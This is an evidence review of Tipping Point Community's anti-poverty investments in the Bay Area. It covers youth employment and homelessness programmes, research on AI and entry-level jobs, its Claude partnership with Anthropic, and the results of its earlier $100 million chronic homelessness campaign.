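Tipping Point has run a programme for this age group before. In 2022, with money from the Visa Foundation, it launched a three-year, $16 million initiative to fund services for young people who were homeless or at risk of it, and to get the region's providers to work together. One grantee, the Mental Health Association of San Mateo County, helps young people find and keep permanent housing and offers education, job services and peer mentoring, which is close to the combination Tipping Point now promises.

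Tipping Point has published few results. Its *Project Investments* reports that the work had helped "over 400 young people" towards finding or keeping a home. The page covers grants active up to January 2024, so the count seems to come from about halfway through the work. Dividing $16 million by 400 gives $40,000 a person, but this overstates the cost because much of the money was still unspent. It would be more useful to know how many of the 400 had been homeless and how many still had a home a year later, but the page gives neither figure.

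It also helped pay for a housing-assistance scheme for young people in seven states, according to Point Source Youth's *The Targeted Housing Assistance Program* (2025). The RYSE Center in Richmond was one of the organisations involved.

Public money matters more than any of these grants. Youth homelessness in California fell by 24 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while homelessness in the state as a whole rose by 24 per cent, according to JBAY (2025), which campaigns for young people leaving foster care. It credits extended foster care and a state homelessness fund that reserves a share for young people. JBAY has an interest in that explanation, though the contrast with the overall trend is striking. The state left the fund out of its 2025–26 budget. A proposal for the following year would have given young people across California $50 million, a tenth of the $500 million total. When the state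 cuts funding like this, a charity's new grants may only keep existing services open.

### Whether AI is closing entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence for this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used data from the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment in each, by age, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers had stayed stable.

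Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 in a revision of the paper and switched to a simpler comparison. Their main sample follows the same firms month by month and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, the two most exposed groups had about 89 in June 2026 and the three least exposed groups had 110. They describe young workers in exposed jobs as 19 per cent behind their peers, because 89 is 19 per cent less than 110.

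The successive headline figures of 13, 16 and 19 per cent exaggerate how fast the gap has grown, because the first two came from the older method. On the new measure, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) is part of a series that now tracks the gap monthly.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss their existing young workers at a higher rate. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 per cent because growth in jobs less exposed to AI offset most of the loss.

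#### Rival explanations

Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in ways unrelated to AI. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have suggested them as a possible cause. Remote work could also make it harder to train beginners. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors allow for each factor. The margins are calculated from their standard errors.

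| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference in this test, but the measure relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies or banks. Allowing for education halves the gap and makes it hard to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect.

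Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the fall but probably not all. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its level in 2018 and 2019. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

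The timing of the decline is another problem for the AI explanation. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they adjust for changes at each firm, and they accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. With improved data, they later report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that these firm-adjusted estimates now depend more on the choice of method.

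The more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The payroll sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to small, new companies, which the sample barely covers.

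#### Evidence from 2026 that points the other way

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was searching for work. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young workers without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

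Fairlie and Wu's result contradicts the payroll study less than it appears to. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager is still employed, so the number of young programmers can fall without raising the unemployment rate. The result is, however, evidence against the idea that AI has left many graduates with no work at all.

Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming argues that employers see less value in hiring a beginner who will work from home, and can now recruit experienced people from anywhere in the country. Fairlie and Wu found some support for a link with remote work. Anders Humlum, quoted in the same OPB article, points to a study of more than 21,000 firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs. Entry-level headcount grew by 12 per cent at the firms that invested most in AI. Fast-growing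 companies tend to buy more software and hire more people, though, so these firms might have grown even faster without AI. Their use of AI could also cost jobs at competitors.

It seems likely that large employers are hiring fewer young people for AI-exposed jobs and that AI is part of the reason, particularly since 2024. The 19 per cent figure is probably much too high as an estimate of AI's effect on young workers nationally.

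#### Whose jobs these are

Many of the exposed jobs are in offices and require a degree, so the young people losing out are often not the ones Tipping Point serves. Low-income families in the Bay Area depend more on other work, including tasks such as clearing tables that a language model can't do. In Tipping Point's figures, families whose main occupation was food preparation, serving, cleaning or grounds maintenance had a poverty rate of 32.9 per cent, about three times that of families in office support.

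But receptionists, bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks are also highly exposed to AI, and many people get these jobs without a degree. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors looked only at occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers had degrees, the most exposed occupations still lost young workers, while the least exposed gained them. This difference appeared among workers up to age 30, which suggests that a few years' experience protects these workers less than it protects graduates. They found a similar pattern among people aged 18 to 21, though the data covered fewer workers and the figures were more erratic.

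For someone from a poor family, a receptionist job is often the way out of restaurant work. If receptionist jobs become scarcer, that person may keep working but stay poor for longer. Graduates who can't get office jobs could also start competing for better-paid jobs that don't require a degree, though the evidence for this is still weak.

### Programmes that have raised young people's earnings

Year Up has the strongest trial results for this age group. Participants aged 18 to 24 receive six months of technical training, mostly for jobs in information technology and finance, then a six-month internship at a large company, with a weekly stipend throughout. Researchers randomly assigned 2,544 applicants in nine cities, 1,669 to the programme and 875 to a comparison group.

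*Innovative Workforce Training Program for Young Adults Produces Largest Earnings Gains* (2018) reported an early 53 per cent increase in earnings. Abt Global's *Evaluating Year Up's Programs for Young Adults* reported a gain of 30 per cent, or $8,251, by the seventh year. The gain held up in dollars but fell as a percentage because the comparison group's pay was rising as its members got older.

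These figures imply that the comparison group earned about $27,500 in the seventh year and the Year Up group nearly $36,000. In the Bay Area, where the 2023 poverty line for one adult was $28,081, that difference could lift a single adult out of poverty. Still, the $8,251 gain is only about a fifth of the $38,400 gap that Lewis and her colleagues measured, even though Year Up is one of the most successful programmes tested.

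Year Up is also expensive, at $28,290 a person, according to AmeriCorps. Companies covered 59 per cent of this by paying Year Up for its interns, which left about $11,600 for donors and others. ACF's *Still Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth*, published by the federal agency that sponsored the trial, put the return to society after five years at $1.66 for each dollar spent. ACF's *Benefits that Last* put it at $2.46 after seven years. A study that stopped after two or three years could easily have made the programme look too expensive.

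The trial also covered a sudden recession. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, the Year Up group's quarterly earnings advantage was $472 larger than in 2019, and its members relied less on unemployment benefits. The extra advantage faded within months, but the result is still encouraging if, as Goldman expects, companies make most of their AI layoffs during a downturn.

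Year Up's model depends on companies wanting junior staff in two fields that are now highly exposed to AI. If those companies take fewer interns, graduates lose their route into a job and the programme loses most of its income. If employers paid nothing, donors would have to pay about two and a half times as much per person. Tipping Point could keep the structure (training, a stipend and a long internship) and train people for other occupations, but hospitals and building contractors may not pay as much for interns as banks did.

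#### Adding housing

Job Corps, a federal scheme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, is the largest tested programme to combine housing with education and work. Most participants live at a training centre while they study and learn a trade. In *Does Job Corps Work?* (2008), Peter Schochet, John Burghardt and Sheena McConnell reported on a randomised trial of about 15,400 applicants. The programme helped people gain qualifications, reduced crime and raised earnings for several years. Tax records showed that the earnings gains lasted longer only for the oldest participants, who had joined in their early twenties.

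That is a warning for the younger half of Tipping Point's age range, since Year Up doesn't take anyone under 18 either. For people aged 15 or 16, the more promising evidence comes from schools. Career academies are small programmes inside high schools that combine ordinary classes with technical courses and work experience. In a randomised trial that James Kemple reported in *Career Academies* (2008), they raised earnings by an average of 11 per cent over the eight years after students were due to graduate.

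Neither trial can isolate the value of housing. A more recent federal programme paid local agencies to coordinate housing and other services for homeless young people, and San Francisco received $2.9 million in the first round, according to HUD, the federal housing department. HUD's *Evaluation of the YHDP Final Report* concentrates on how local systems changed, and emphasises coordinated services and giving young people who have been homeless a say in the design. Those principles are sensible, but they aren't evidence that adding a job coach to housing raises young people's earnings.

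### What is known of the new grantees

In its announcement, Tipping Point doesn't name any grantees for this area or say whether the new work continues the Youth Homelessness Initiative, a three-year program that should have ended around 2025. The Mental Health Association of San Mateo County would be an obvious candidate for a grant given its earlier role, but that is a guess.

The choice of grantees will determine whom the programme helps and how. Keeping a 15-year-old in school requires tutors and counsellors, and the effect on earnings won't be visible for a decade, while a homeless 23-year-old needs housing immediately and a paid job soon after. Tipping Point says it aims to "prevent disconnection", which suggests an emphasis on people who are still in school or work. If most of the money goes to them, the 56,000 who are already out of both may receive little of it.

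## AI tools for the nonprofits that serve poor residents

Tipping Point wants its fourth area of investment to help grantees' staff spend less time on paperwork and more with clients. The partnership with Anthropic behind this work was announced on 2 December 2025. Its terms are public, and so are results from a related training programme.

### The terms of the partnership

Up to 50 grantees, fewer than half of those Tipping Point funds, can use Claude Enterprise, a version of Anthropic's AI model with extra security features and controls for administrators. Anthropic provides it free for six months and Tipping Point pays for the next 12, according to Tipping Point Community's *Tipping Point and Anthropic Partner to Bring AI to Bay Area Nonprofits* (2025). Anthropic also offers training, one-to-one sessions for some grantees, and a discount after the 18 months. A grantee that started in January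 2026 would have to start paying in July 2027.

Anthropic offers any nonprofit discounts of up to 75 per cent, a free course, and connectors that link Claude to donor databases and directories of funders, under a wider programme called Claude for Nonprofits. About 25,000 nonprofits were using the programme by October 2026, most with fewer than ten staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (2026). Tipping Point's grantees also get 18 months of free use and some individual help.

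The partners did not publish a price per user. If 50 grantees each took 40 licences, a year would cost Tipping Point $360,000 at $15 a month per licence, or $1.44 million at $60. Even the higher figure is less than 4 per cent of the $40.3 million. Tipping Point will probably spend a small part of the money on this area unless it also pays for technical staff or better data systems.

It isn't clear how many of Tipping Point's grantees have signed up. Anthropic reports testing Claude with more than 60 grantees of Tipping Point and two similar funders, Robin Hood in New York and the Constellation Fund in Minnesota, but doesn't give a separate figure for Tipping Point.

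### The JVS accelerator

The most detailed results come from the Economic Mobility AI Accelerator, a three-month course that JVS ran with three partners for 18 California nonprofits. JVS announced the course in September 2025, before Tipping Point and Anthropic made their partnership public. Tipping Point and Anthropic helped fund the course, along with Google, Salesforce and the Crankstart foundation. The 18 nonprofits included JVS itself, JobTrain and Opportunity Junction, three of the four grantees that will recruit for the Opportunity Fund.

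From January to March 2026, staff learned the basics of AI and studied how it was changing the labour market. Each organisation then chose a problem in its own work and built a tool for it with a coach's help. Guest speakers came from Anthropic, the UC Berkeley Labor Center and elsewhere. In late February, more than fifty practitioners and funders met in San Francisco for two days to test prototypes, according to JVS's *Economic Mobility AI Accelerator Brings Workforce Practitioners to SF for Design Sprint* (2026). Tipping Point had said each organisation would leave with new technical skills, customised AI tools and a plan for using them.

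JVS's *Building AI Readiness for Workforce Organizations* (2026) gives average scores on a five-point scale before and after the course.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applying AI to the organisation's work | 2.89 | 4.06 |
| Use of AI across the organisation | 2.12 | 3.29 |
| Confidence with AI | 3.23 | 4.28 |
| Openness to AI | 4.45 | 4.55 |

These are large gains, but JVS doesn't say how many people answered, and there was no comparison group. Some participants would have learned a good deal about AI in early 2026 anyway. The participants were also enthusiastic before the first session, with an openness score of 4.45, so staff who dislike the technology might gain less.

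The course promised finished tools, but many organisations left with pilots still in development. Those that picked one narrow task made the most progress. JVS attributed most of the obstacles to problems that predated the course, such as client records scattered across several systems and unclear rules about who could approve a new tool. A Claude licence solves none of these problems, so Tipping Point has reason to spend some of this money on databases and technical help.

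### How AI could write a case note

One of the narrow tasks was writing case notes, the records social workers and job coaches keep of each client meeting. First Place for Youth, which houses young people who have been in foster care, built a tool for this called Note Ninja. JVS doesn't describe how it works, but a typical process would be as follows.

Suppose a caseworker meets five young people a day and spends 20 minutes writing up each meeting, a total of 100 minutes (all times in this example are invented). With an AI tool, she spends four minutes typing rough points, which the tool turns into full sentences under the headings that her employer or the county requires. She then spends six minutes checking the draft against her memory of the meeting, correcting it and filing it. Her notes now take 50 minutes a day, which frees about four hours a week. On a busy afternoon she will be tempted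 to skip the checking, which would save another half hour a day.

Checking matters because a fluent draft can hide a mistake. Suppose her rough points include "sister might take him in", and the tool writes that the client will move in with his sister. A colleague who reads the note a month later may conclude that he no longer needs a flat. Courts, benefits offices and other charities sometimes rely on these records too. An error can also spread when someone asks the AI to summarise a year of notes for a funder.

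Leaks of client information could do more harm than AI errors. Case notes may record a client's immigration status, drug use or criminal history, or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. A worker might paste such a note into a personal AI account that her employer doesn't control. An administrator might connect an AI tool to a shared drive without noticing that the drive holds client files, so that any colleague could find them by asking the tool a question.

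Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's work with nonprofits, wrote in *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (2025) that these organisations handle sensitive data and "can't afford to get it wrong". Claude Enterprise should be safer than personal accounts because administrators can control who uses it and how. But neither the December announcement nor Tipping Point's later article on the partnership includes rules for client data.

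A grantee would need at least these safeguards:

- a contract that says how long the supplier keeps the data and bars it from training AI models on them
- a rule that staff use only the employer's account and leave out names and addresses where they can
- a named worker who checks and signs every note
- the consent of everyone present if the tool records the meeting, which California law requires for confidential conversations

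Someone also has to review the software as it changes. In October 2026, Anthropic released an add-on that installs automatically for verified nonprofits on the Team and Enterprise plans, according to Digital Matters' *The Claude for Nonprofits Plugin* (2026). A charity with eight staff usually doesn't have an IT manager to review a new feature like this, as a large charity does.

Reports to funders are a safer place to start. Staff can give the AI totals without any client's name, and a manager can compare the draft with the original spreadsheet. The most likely harm is a wrong number, for example if the tool lists 120 people as finishing a course when 120 enrolled and 96 finished.

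### Measured results and testimonials

Everyone who tested Note Ninja reported spending less time on notes, writing better ones and feeling less stressed. Three-quarters reported more time with clients and less work after hours. JVS calls these results "striking", but it doesn't say how many people took part, and there could have been as few as four. Nobody seems to have timed the work or had an outsider grade the notes.

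Reports on other courses for nonprofits give similar results. In New York, Tech:NYC found that 90 per cent of one group planned to keep using the methods they were taught. The Overdeck Family Foundation reported that 93 per cent of participants from 22 organisations "improved" at solving problems with AI, "up from 29%" at the start. That comparison is hard to interpret, since nobody could have improved before the course began. All these figures describe how staff felt about AI, not what happened to clients.

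Medicine has stronger evidence on nearly the same task. Paul Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to one of two AI tools that draft notes from a recording of the visit, or to a comparison group. The researchers measured writing time from computer logs. One tool reduced it by 9.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the other by 1.7 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. Doctors also reported occasional mistakes in the drafts that could have affected a patient's care.

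A 9.5 per cent saving would give the invented caseworker less than ten minutes a day, not 50. The trial may understate what AI can do for her, because the doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits and the models of late 2024 were much weaker than today's. Still, the trial is a reason not to rely on people's impressions of how much time they save.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed staff at 17 English and Scottish councils for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). Social workers said AI saved them time, but some also described false statements in AI-written records, including one that a client had suicidal thoughts when the client had said no such thing. The interviews show that such errors get into drafts about vulnerable people, but not how common they are.

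Anthropic's published testimonials are even weaker evidence. The company chose which customers to feature, and it doesn't explain how they measured their gains. IDinsight, a research organisation, reports working "up to 16×" faster, which is its best case. Anthropic also writes that the Epilepsy Foundation provides support through Claude to 3.4 million Americans with epilepsy, but that appears to be the number who have the condition, not the number who have used the service. Kelly claims that AI can cut 100 hours of work on grant proposals and reports to 20, but cites no study.

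### Whether saved hours reach clients

Tipping Point Community's argument depends on what staff do with the time they save. In *Nonprofits Are on the Frontlines, They Shouldn’t Be Last To Benefit* (2026), the charity argued that administrative work makes families wait longer for stable housing and adds weeks to a worker's path to a good job. This is true where paperwork causes the delay. But faster paperwork won't shorten a family's wait for a flat that nobody has built, or help a construction course place more people than local apprenticeships will take.

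The gains could be worthwhile where staff time limits how much service a nonprofit can provide. If a job coach with 40 clients saves four hours a week, she can take on about four more people or give each client six more minutes a week. She could instead go home on time, which adds no service directly but might persuade her to stay in a job that people often leave, and clients do better with a coach they know. Or her employer, short of money after public cuts, might leave the next vacancy unfilled, so that clients get the same service at a lower cost.

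The tasks Anthropic is studying with the three funders' grantees include writing grant proposals, keeping in touch with donors and preparing documents for boards and regulators. A charity that writes better proposals may win more money, but if every charity does the same, funders will receive more proposals and have no more to give. Tipping Point could save its grantees some of this work without AI by asking for shorter reports.

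The most useful test under way may be at Per Scholas, the training provider whose computer support courses did well in the WorkAdvance trial. During the accelerator, Per Scholas built a career guidance assistant for its learners. Its coaches estimated that the assistant could halve their administrative work, and Per Scholas was preparing a pilot with 500 learners to see whether more of them found jobs. The pilot will give much better evidence of the assistant's effect if some randomly chosen learners get the usual coaching without it.

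Tipping Point could have run a similar test by randomly choosing which 25 of its 50 grantees got Claude first, then comparing clients' waiting times and results six months later. With only 50 organisations, the test would have detected large effects at best, but it would still have provided better evidence than a survey of users.

### The objection to Anthropic's role

Anthropic sells a technology that its chief executive expects to eliminate many entry-level jobs. Through this partnership it gains up to 50 organisations as customers and the public approval of a respected anti-poverty charity. Cobbs called adopting tools that improve efficiency "a moral imperative" in the release announcing the deal. Money that donors gave to fight poverty pays for the product for 12 of the 18 months. By then staff will have built their routines around Claude, and changing supplier would mean retraining them.

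Free trials are also a common way to win customers. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team*, reported that young companies can get a year free, twice as long as Tipping Point's grantees, though on a more basic plan. Schools can get the Enterprise version free, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for schools and districts*. The OpenAI Foundation instead awarded $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The grants averaged about $195,000, and recipients could spend them on anything, including rent or a competitor's software.

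Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, has made a broader version of the objection, about Anthropic's giving in general rather than Tipping Point. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told Gamboa (2026) in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. She thinks the public, through government, should decide what AI companies owe the people their products affect.

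There are several good replies. Grantees need help now, because public funding is falling and more people are asking for services. In a Chronicle of Philanthropy survey that JVS cites, 88 per cent of nonprofits said tight budgets had kept them from adopting new technology, and only 46 per cent were using AI. Many employees will use AI whether or not their employer pays for it, and they are less likely to leak client data from an account the employer controls. The training should also be useful with other AI products. Anthropic's money did not keep criticism out of the accelerator, since JVS warns in its report on the program that AI can intensify work and increase the surveillance of workers.

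On balance, the deal looks good for grantees while it lasts, because they get useful software and support free. The objection applies more to how Tipping Point chose the product and how it will judge the results. The December announcement mentions no comparison with rival products, and neither partner has much reason to publish disappointing figures. Tipping Point could address most of these concerns by publishing the price it pays and letting grantees spend the same subsidy on another supplier. After July 2027, it could also report how many grantees keep Claude when they have to pay for it themselves.

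#### Money between the two organisations

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, spoke at the 2026 Benefit. In Tipping Point Community's release the next morning, she called San Francisco a place of "enormous possibility" that people do not share equally, and said Anthropic was proud to bring AI tools to nonprofits.

There is no evidence that the software deal came with a donation from Anthropic to Tipping Point. The announcements of the partnership and of the $40 million mention no cash gift, though the company could have given privately or its employees could have bought gala tickets.

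Anthropic has since also started giving to local charities through a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced on 10 November 2026 that the company had committed $50 million to the fund. The first four grants, totalling $500,000, went to a food bank, the Tenderloin charity GLIDE, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. The rest will go to Bay Area organisations by the end of 2027, and Tipping Point or its grantees could be among them.

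Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A Bay Area charity that hopes for some of this money has a reason to avoid criticising Anthropic's product, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

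### Claude Corps

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a similar programme, Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 early-career workers in nonprofits across the country for a year. The company will initially spend $150 million on it, nearly four times what Tipping Point raised. Tipping Point's grantees get software and lessons, while Claude Corps hosts also get a full-time worker whose job is to make the software useful.

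Anthropic pays each fellow $85,000 a year plus benefits. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to students from low-income families, employs the fellows and helps train them. Fellows spend five hours a week in training and the rest working for their host nonprofit. At least 400 nonprofits will host fellows, and each will receive a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits. Salaries come to $85 million and the host grants to about $4 million, which leaves roughly $61 million of the $150 million for benefits, training, management and other costs.

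The first 100 fellows were due to start in October 2026, with two more groups in March and August 2027. In late October Anthropic added consultants for nonprofits that need help with a shorter project.

The programme is also a way into work for young people. Applicants must be over 18 and have less than two years of full-time experience, but they don't need a degree, so someone from a Tipping Point-funded training course could apply. The salary is nearly 50% more than the average of about $58,000 earned by graduates of those courses. But 1,000 places nationwide will hardly affect the Bay Area's job market, and many university graduates with stronger CVs will want them.

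Jim Shelton, who runs the funder Blue Meridian Partners, defended Claude Corps in *Former Obama official on AI anxiety and the depression nobody remembers* (Shelton, 2026). He argued that charities have long been the last to get new technology because they lacked the money and expertise to adopt it early, and that a trained 22-year-old can now build what once took a team of consultants. But if a fellow builds a scheduling system for a food bank and leaves at the end of the fellowship year, somebody else has to fix it when it breaks, and the free credits may have run out too.

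The conflict of interest is greater here than in the Tipping Point deal because Anthropic pays people to promote use of its own product inside 400 organisations, but charity donors do not pay the fellows' salaries. Social Finance, a nonprofit that is also an investment adviser, will lead the evaluation and measure how far hosts have advanced their missions and how fellows' careers develop. Anthropic will decide after the first year whether to continue. It has not said whether the evaluation will compare hosts with similar nonprofits that applied but did not get a fellow.

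## What Tipping Point's earlier $100 million campaign achieved

In 2017 Tipping Point promised $100 million for the Chronic Homelessness Initiative, a campaign to halve chronic homelessness in San Francisco within five years. It spent the money, and its grants produced a cheaper kind of apartment building and a rental programme that the city later took over. But by early 2022 the number of chronically homeless people was about a quarter higher than in 2017. The campaign is the closest precedent for the 2026 appeal, because both times Tipping Point raised most of the money from one family to work on a problem that depends heavily on public spending.

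### The target and the counts

Under the federal definition, people are chronically homeless if they have a mental illness, a physical disability or an addiction and have been homeless for at least a year, or repeatedly over time. Chronically homeless people made up 36 per cent of San Francisco's homeless population in 2024. The city counts homeless people on a single night, normally every two years.

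| Year of count | Chronically homeless people | Change since previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,629 | |
| 2017 | 2,138 | +31% |
| 2019 | 3,030 | +42% |
| 2022 | 2,691 | −11% |
| 2024 | 2,989 | +11% |

The figures up to 2019 are from *Homelessness*, by the San Francisco Controller's Office. The later figures are from *2022 Point-in-Time Count Results* and *San Francisco 2024 Homelessness Point-In-Time Count* (2024), both by the San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing.

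Tipping Point wanted no more than 1,056 people to be chronically homeless by 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can $100 Million Change San Francisco’s Response to Homelessness?* (2023). That is slightly less than half of 2,138, probably because the goal covered only individual adults, not families. Tipping Point had planned to judge the result by a count in January 2023, but the pandemic disrupted the city's schedule, and the nearest full counts were in 2022 and 2024. In both, the number of chronically homeless people was more than two and a half times the target.

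These figures are partly estimates. Researchers estimate how many people sleeping outside are chronically homeless by interviewing a sample about their health and how long they have been homeless. The 2024 survey of 956 people had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, or about 250 people if applied to the whole homeless population. The campaign would still have missed its goal with an error of that size, but the fall of 339 between 2019 and 2022 is less certain.

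### Where the money went

Fourteen donors gave most of the money. The financier Charles Schwab and his wife, Helen, gave $65 million, about the same share of the total as the Sobratos gave in 2026.

Tipping Point hired the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, to follow the campaign. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Did a $100 Million Effort Reduce Homelessness?* (2024) reports the institute's final figures. Tipping Point spent nearly $100.7 million on 32 programmes. Almost $69 million went to creating housing, $12.3 million to improving the city's response to chronic homelessness, and $10.3 million to preventing people from becoming chronically homeless. Operations, staff and evaluation cost another $9.1 million. The board may have covered this, as it covers Tipping Point's other running costs.

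### Building flats on a parking lot

The largest grant, $50 million of the Schwabs' gift, paid for a new way of building permanent supportive housing, which is subsidised rental housing with support, such as a case manager, and no limit on how long tenants can stay. Developers in San Francisco usually need to secure public funding before they can buy a site or do much of the design, and the wait adds to the cost.

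*Evaluation of the Homes for the Homeless Fund* (Rinzler, Alvarez-Nissen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tipping Point's partners changed the order of events for Tahanan, a building of 145 studio flats in the South of Market district.

- The Housing Accelerator Fund, a nonprofit lender, used the donated money to buy a parking lot and start construction before it knew whether public funding would come through.
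- The city's supervisors changed the zoning of the site. The developer, Mercy Housing, could then use a state law that limits local reviews, and it got planning approval in four months instead of the usual two years.
- A factory in Vallejo made the flats in pairs while workers prepared the site.
- The city agreed to lease the finished building for about $2 million a year, enough to cover payments on a 30-year loan. Tax credits paid for part of the rest.

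Tahanan cost about $377,000 per flat, compared with a median of $642,000 for 25 similar developments in the city. It took one month longer than the three-year goal. The Housing Accelerator Fund then reused part of the Schwabs' money, along with state funds, to convert two hotels. The three projects created more than 500 homes.

Much of the saving came from making the flats small. They are 260 square feet each, while the median in the comparison group was nearly 400. Tahanan cost about as much per square foot as other all-studio buildings, and its saving per flat against them was 34 per cent rather than 41. The figures also leave out the cost of land. Most affordable housing in San Francisco is built on public or donated sites, whereas Tahanan's backers had to buy theirs, so including land would narrow the gap.

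Mercy Housing also avoided several rules that apply when the city helps pay for construction, including requirements to hire small local firms and commission public art. Other developers are unlikely to save as much unless the city relaxes those rules for them. *Strategies to Lower Cost & Speed Housing Production*, an earlier case study from the Association of Bay Area Governments, forecast a smaller saving of 25 per cent.

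Tipping Point says it showed how to build in half the usual time, but Rinzler and colleagues could not test that claim. Most of the other sites already had planning approval when their developers acquired them, so the researchers could only compare the time from approval to opening. Tahanan, a first attempt, took 944 days, 41 per cent less than the 1,606 days for a typical comparison project.

Donated money made construction faster and cheaper, but it did not replace public money. The city pays about $13,800 a year per flat for the lease, and also pays for support services.

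### Renting private flats

San Francisco had mostly housed chronically homeless people in dedicated buildings, many in the Tenderloin, a neighbourhood with a lot of poverty and drug use. The Flexible Housing Subsidy Pool, or Flex Pool, let homeless people rent ordinary flats elsewhere. The nonprofit Brilliant Corners launched it in July 2020, copying a programme in Los Angeles that had housed more than 10,000 people since 2014.

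Brilliant Corners finds landlords who will accept tenants with low incomes, bad credit or a past eviction. Tenants choose a flat and pay up to 30 per cent of their income towards the rent. The pool pays the rest, so the landlord gets the market rate. A case manager helps the tenant with things like health care. Suppose a tenant receives $1,200 a month in disability benefits and finds a flat for $2,000 a month. She would pay $360 and the pool would pay $1,640, or nearly $20,000 a year.

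One tenant, Linda Lockhart, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she had rented several flats before and lost each one after she started drinking again. In May 2021 she was living in a hotel that the government was paying for during the pandemic. Through the Flex Pool, she rented a flat near her doctor and case manager.

Tipping Point gave $8 million of the $11 million that donors provided to start the pool, and paid the rent subsidies for the first 200 people. Its share comes to $40,000 a person, including set-up costs. The city took over the payments at the end of 2022 and promised subsidies for 525 more people. The pool has since housed more than 1,000 people, according to Tipping Point's account in Stanford PACS's *Homelessness in San Francisco is Visible, Tragic, and Solvable*.

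The Flex Pool is probably the campaign's best example of a grant that changed what the city did. Cynthia Nagendra, a deputy director of the city's homelessness department, told the Urban Institute "I don't know if it would've happened" without Tipping Point's money. Her colleagues had doubted that landlords would rent to people who had been homeless. The Los Angeles programme had already shown that many would, but Shireen McSpadden, the department's director, said the department could not spend public money on a new approach until someone had shown that it worked.

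### Moving On and the smaller programmes

The Moving On programme helped people in supportive housing who no longer needed a case manager but couldn't afford a flat on their own. It gave them federal rent vouchers and help finding somewhere to live, which freed their old rooms for people who were still homeless. Tipping Point put $1.2 million into Brilliant Corners' work in 2017, according to Tipping Point Community's *Program Snapshot*. Tipping Point Community's *Homelessness Solutions, Partnership and Hope* (2018) reports that the programme had moved 136 people after about a year. By the end of the campaign, it had moved 373.

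These moves reduced homelessness only if the city filled the rooms the tenants left, which it did not always do. Giving Compass' *Progress Against Chronic Homelessness in 2021 in the Bay Area* (2022), which summarizes an Urban Institute progress report, lists vacant supportive housing and slow, inconsistent referrals among the main problems in 2021.

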